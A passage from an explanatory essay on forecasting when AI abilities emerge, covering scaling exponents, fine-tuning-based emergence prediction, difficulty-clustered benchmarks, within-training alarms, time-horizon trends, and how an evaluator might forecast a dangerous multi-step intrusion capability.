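If γ is uncertain by 0.1 and the task is 1,000 times as hard as the hardest one measured, the predicted width is uncertain by a factor of 1000^0.1, or about 2, and the parameter count by a factor of 4. On the timeline above, that moves the forecast date by a year in either direction. An error in *a* changes the dates for 10% and 90% success but not the date for 50%.

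Real estimates are much less precise than this. In the recall study by Ravulapalli and Chadha, the exponent of 0.82 had an interval from 0.67 to 1.25. Under the central estimate, handling 1,000 times as many pairs would take about 4,600 times the parameters, but across the interval this ranges from 250 to 30,000 times. Even that range assumes the power law continues. A hidden logarithm, like the one in the threshold for storing facts, would add an error that the interval doesn't include.

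### When the training recipe changes

Data, depth and training method affect the constant C, so changing them shifts the threshold even if a and b stay the same. With a = 4, a method that halves the threshold width at every difficulty multiplies C by 2⁴ = 16 and makes every date on the timeline a year earlier.

Steady progress in methods has the same effect as faster growth in width. If data grows in proportion to parameters, training compute grows as w⁴ at fixed depth. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, but it would make a year of better methods equivalent to multiplying width by about 1.6 (the fourth root of 6). If width itself also doubles every year, effective width would grow by a factor of about 3.1 a year, and the time from 10% to 90%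 success would fall from 1.6 years to about one year.

The mix of training data can matter as much as model size. In the Qwen2.5 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups when exam questions made up 10% of the text. At 5%, most runs failed to answer in the required format, and above 20%, all scored around the guessing level or better. A forecast based on model size alone would have shown no change. Adding layers can also bring a sudden gain. In their addition task, with eight attention heads per layer, runs that handled longer sums first appeared at three layers.

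Even models of the same width can differ in how efficiently they learn. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads kept improving how efficiently transformers learned their artificial tasks, while enlarging each head helped little beyond a minimum size. On one of these tasks, a different architecture, MLP-Mixer, learned the required pattern about ten times as efficiently as a transformer.

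Some changes alter γ itself. In transitive inference, writing out the steps raised γ for depth from 1 to 2, which would lengthen the wait for chains eight times as long from three years to six.

### Splitting easy questions from hard ones

The joint rule works only if current models can already do some version of the task. When every model scores near chance, forecasters need another signal. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for one by separating easy questions from hard ones.

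Researchers tested 56 language models on multiple-choice questions and scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the right option. As training compute increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so overall accuracy stayed flat until performance on easy questions began to rise again.

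One hard question shows how models can get worse with size before they improve. It asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models tended to overlook the "doesn't" and gave the correct answer an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. A model that has learned physics but still misses the negation will be more confident in the wrong answer.

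Wu and Lo made their forecasts using only models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply. They sorted the questions into three groups by difficulty, then fitted a degree-5 polynomial to the easy group and a degree-2 polynomial to the hard group. They extended both curves to larger models, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On all three datasets (exam questions, arithmetic and questions in Persian), this method captured the rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to accuracy.

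This is weaker than a real forecast. Wu and Lo located the take-off by hand on the complete accuracy curve, then used it to decide which models to leave out. Someone forecasting in advance would not know whether the take-off was near. Wu and Lo also chose the polynomial degrees after seeing the shapes of the curves, and a degree-5 polynomial can turn sharply just outside the range of its data.

### Fine-tuning to bring the threshold forward

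Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made the task easier for models by training them further on it, instead of choosing easier questions. A model that fails with only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after this training, and training on more examples allows weaker models to succeed.

They measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss, L, which is the average error in predicting the next token and falls as models improve. Performance on a task follows

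performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

It stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. E is the point of emergence, and it depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to fit. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and fitted both formulas together. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the predicted point of emergence without fine-tuning. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, left out of the fit, showed where it really was.

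Using all the copies of the small model, the predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tasks (nats are the unit of loss). The researchers then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked:

| Task | Lead in training compute | Equivalent factor in width |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 1.44 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 1.41 |
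| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 1.23 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 1.17 |

The last column assumes that data grows in proportion to parameters at fixed depth. If width doubles every year, the best of these leads is about six months. Earlier predictions missed by more than 0.1 nats, some by much more. On the mathematics problems, one prediction narrowly failed between two that succeeded, so the lead there is somewhat uncertain.

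The method passed a test with changed training data. A second series of models, trained on different text, acquired the exam ability at a higher loss than the first series, with loss measured on the same set of web pages for both. The method correctly predicted which series would acquire the ability first, using only the 3-billion-parameter models from each.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. They predicted that the ability would emerge 0.15 nats further on, at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). If 0.15 nats takes 4.6 times the parameters at this scale, 0.1 nats takes nearly 3 times as many, so a prediction could be off by 0.1 nats and meet their standard of success but be wrong about model size by a factor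 of nearly 3. They note that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Later methods and tests

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, returned to grouping questions by difficulty and tested the idea on a much larger model. They trained eight smaller models, starting at 122 million parameters, and used them to predict the scores of a model with 70 billion. Each small model answered every question 100 times. Questions whose success rates rose in a similar way across the models formed a cluster, and each cluster got its own curve:

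accuracy = g + (1 − g) · exp(−a · C^(−b) − c)

Here C is training compute, g is the accuracy from guessing, c limits the attainable accuracy, and a and b set how accuracy rises. These letters are unrelated to the exponents in the joint rule. The average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points, and the largest was 2.68. Predicting from the loss gave an average error of 5.29 points, and using a single curve per benchmark gave 3.10.

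The method does not fully solve the problem of forecasting abilities that haven't appeared yet. Xu and colleagues leave out any cluster of questions on which the small models show no progress, and estimate the full score from the rest. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, only 53% of the questions remained. They convert the score on the remaining questions into a full score using results from existing models, including one with 72 billion parameters. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet, forecasters would have no such results to calibrate against.

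Errors also grew when the architecture changed. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, slightly worse than the single-curve method's maximum of 7.86.

Forecasts based on loss have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Performance on common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in one study and a regular one in another, although both studies trained models on the same text. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

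Part of the disagreement may come from comparing models trained on different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. But Xu and colleagues found that, among their own models with the same training loss, smaller ones could beat larger ones on an exam benchmark, and the learning-rate schedule affected mathematics scores. Snell and colleagues' formula has no term for either effect.

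Averages are also easier to predict than single tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Owen could predict models' combined score on BIG-Bench but not their scores on its individual tasks. Someone worried about one dangerous ability has to forecast that ability alone, which is harder.

### Forecasting within a training run

Another approach is to watch for internal changes while a model trains. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies how small two-layer transformers learn to continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. The models first develop an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe forecasts that the ability will emerge when a measure of this attention reaches 0.10.

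In 30 runs that differed only in the seed, the ability appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm, with about 15% of the run still to go at that point. The runs acquired the ability in nearly the same order as their alarms (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Width-based rules treat these differences between seeds as chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) does too, because it uses settings such as batch size and context length and therefore predicts the same time for every seed.

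Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, one with a wider network and one with a different artificial language. The predicted interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10 runs, respectively. The rule failed when Howe halved either the learning rate or the batch size, which made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule did better, because the alarm came at about 84% of the time to the ability in all set-ups, and it passed a further test in 5 of 5 runs.

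To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not acquire the ability. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all 10 such networks. Also requiring an early sign of the ability itself removed all 10 false alarms. This works because researchers know how networks build this ability, but they have no comparable account of most abilities of large models. Zhilin Zhao still lists forecasting a threshold from small-scale tests and internal variables as an open problem.

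### The order in which abilities appear

If models acquired abilities in a fixed order, a forecaster could use each one as a warning of the next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found evidence for a fairly stable order. It tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80%. The order had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation dropped substantially when the paper defined success relative to each model's own best score.

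Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the ability to do the combined task appeared no earlier than the ability to do either part. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 cases before both.

The study also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks from those of tasks with similar internal representations in the model. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. But they used the other tasks' scores from the same points in training, so they estimated a missing curve and did not forecast later scores. The study also took the representations from questions that the model answered correctly, so the method can't cover an ability the model completely lacks.

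In September 2026, Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, re-examined the published learning curves to see whether they reveal what sets the order. Suppose the loss on a task falls with scale x as

L = L∞ + C · x^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches. The model passes a required loss ε at

x = (C / (ε − L∞))^(1/α)

With C = 1, α = 0.5 and a required loss 0.1 above the floor, the loss crosses the required level at x = 100. The crossing moves to about 400 if C doubles, if the floor rises until the gap is 0.05, or if α falls to 0.38. We can't tell from the crossing point alone which of these differences made one task cross later than another, and the three have different consequences for still larger models.

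Wang then tested whether the links between tasks explain the order. If they do, models should agree more on the order of a combined task and one of its parts than on the order of two unrelated tasks. In a first comparison, models did agree more on the related pairs, for all five accuracy thresholds and both of the measures that need no threshold. But only the related pairs contained combined tasks, so the two sets of pairs also differed in the kind of task.

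To remove this difference, Wang compared each combined task with its own parts and with unrelated simple tasks. Agreement was 0.03 higher for the real parts than for the unrelated tasks when measured by the area under the learning curve (range −0.04 to 0.09), but 0.07 lower when measured by the steepest rise in the curve (range −0.18 to 0.03), and both ranges include zero.

The data can't settle the matter because they consist of four curves per task, from models in three families that differ simultaneously in size, training recipe, saved checkpoints and evaluation. The simple tasks also differ in difficulty, format and how often they appear in training. Wang proposes starting with a small system in which researchers can see directly what the network has learned. In a second stage, they would train at least two kinds of network on each of two kinds of task, repeat the training with several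 seeds, and measure the internal representations before looking at the loss.

None of this contradicts the correlation of 0.81. A forecaster can still use the order for models trained in similar ways, but has no basis for predicting how that order would change with different data.

### A forecast that fell behind

Trend extrapolation doesn't require a theory of what drives the order or the threshold, but it works only if the trend continues. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviewed such a forecast in March. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest METR time horizon, at about 5 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

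In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the horizon had doubled twice a year, it would have been less than 7 hours. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To go from 12 to 100 hours in ten months, the horizon would have to double about every three months.

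The new measurement's wide interval included the value that the old trend implied, so the measurement alone did not refute the trend. Cotra also relied on more direct evidence. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

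METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people 8 hours or more. With so few hard tasks, the forecast was most uncertain in that range, which was also the most important one.

Cotra also doubts that hours will remain a good measure of difficulty. Most month-long software projects can be divided into shorter pieces, so an agent that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might make progress on projects of any length. In the joint rule, γ would then fall towards zero for long tasks, and agents would improve much faster than the earlier trend suggests. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because planning the split for a six-month project might itself take two months.

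A single horizon is also weak evidence of reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will complete half of certain easily checked software tasks that take people years to decades, but will reach 90% success only on tasks that take hours or days. If the 50% horizon were 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon were 8 hours, success would fall from 90% to 50% over a 250-fold increase in task length. A forecast of the 50% horizon would then be a poor guide to when people could rely on the agents.

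### What an evaluator can do

Suppose an evaluator wants to know when models will be able to complete a 30-step intrusion into a test network. Current models almost always fail, so testing the full task provides little information. The evaluator can build shorter versions, fix the measure of difficulty before testing, and run every version on several models from one family with the same training recipe. The evaluator should then track the number of steps at which half of the attempts succeed.

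If that number is 4 steps at width 1,000, 6 at width 2,000 and 9 at width 4,000, each doubling of width multiplies it by 1.5, and γ is about 1.7. Reaching 30 steps then takes about three more doublings, to a width of about 32,000. This estimate is sensitive to error in the last measurement. If the correct value was 8 instead of 9, a line through the first and last points on log-log axes gives a width of about 56,000, and if it was 10, about 21,000.

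The shorter versions of a task, which look easier to people, must also be easier for the model. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to compute whether a fixed selection of earlier bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks could learn the task when the selection included very few or nearly all of the bits. Selections of intermediate size got harder as the total number of bits grew, and at 32 bits the networks couldn't learn them. An evaluator who measured difficulty by the size of the selection would see success fall and then rise again as the selection grew.

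A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold for a dangerous task, because an attacker can try again. At a 5% success rate, 14 independent attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one success. If a = 4 and width doubles every year, models reach 5% about a year before they reach 50%. The evaluator should therefore also record the number of steps at 5% and 90% success, which shows whether the curves keep their shape. Fine-tuning the models on the shorter versions can give another early estimate. The evaluator needs to check any internal warning sign against models known to lack the ability, as in Howe's experiments.

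The published forecast should state its tested range. In this example, the fit covers 4 to 9 steps, widths of 1,000 to 4,000 and one training recipe. The 30-step prediction involves more than three times as many steps as the highest measured halfway point and a model about eight times as wide as the widest tested. A new model with different data, more layers or a new method of reasoning needs new measurements on the short versions before the old curve is applied to it.
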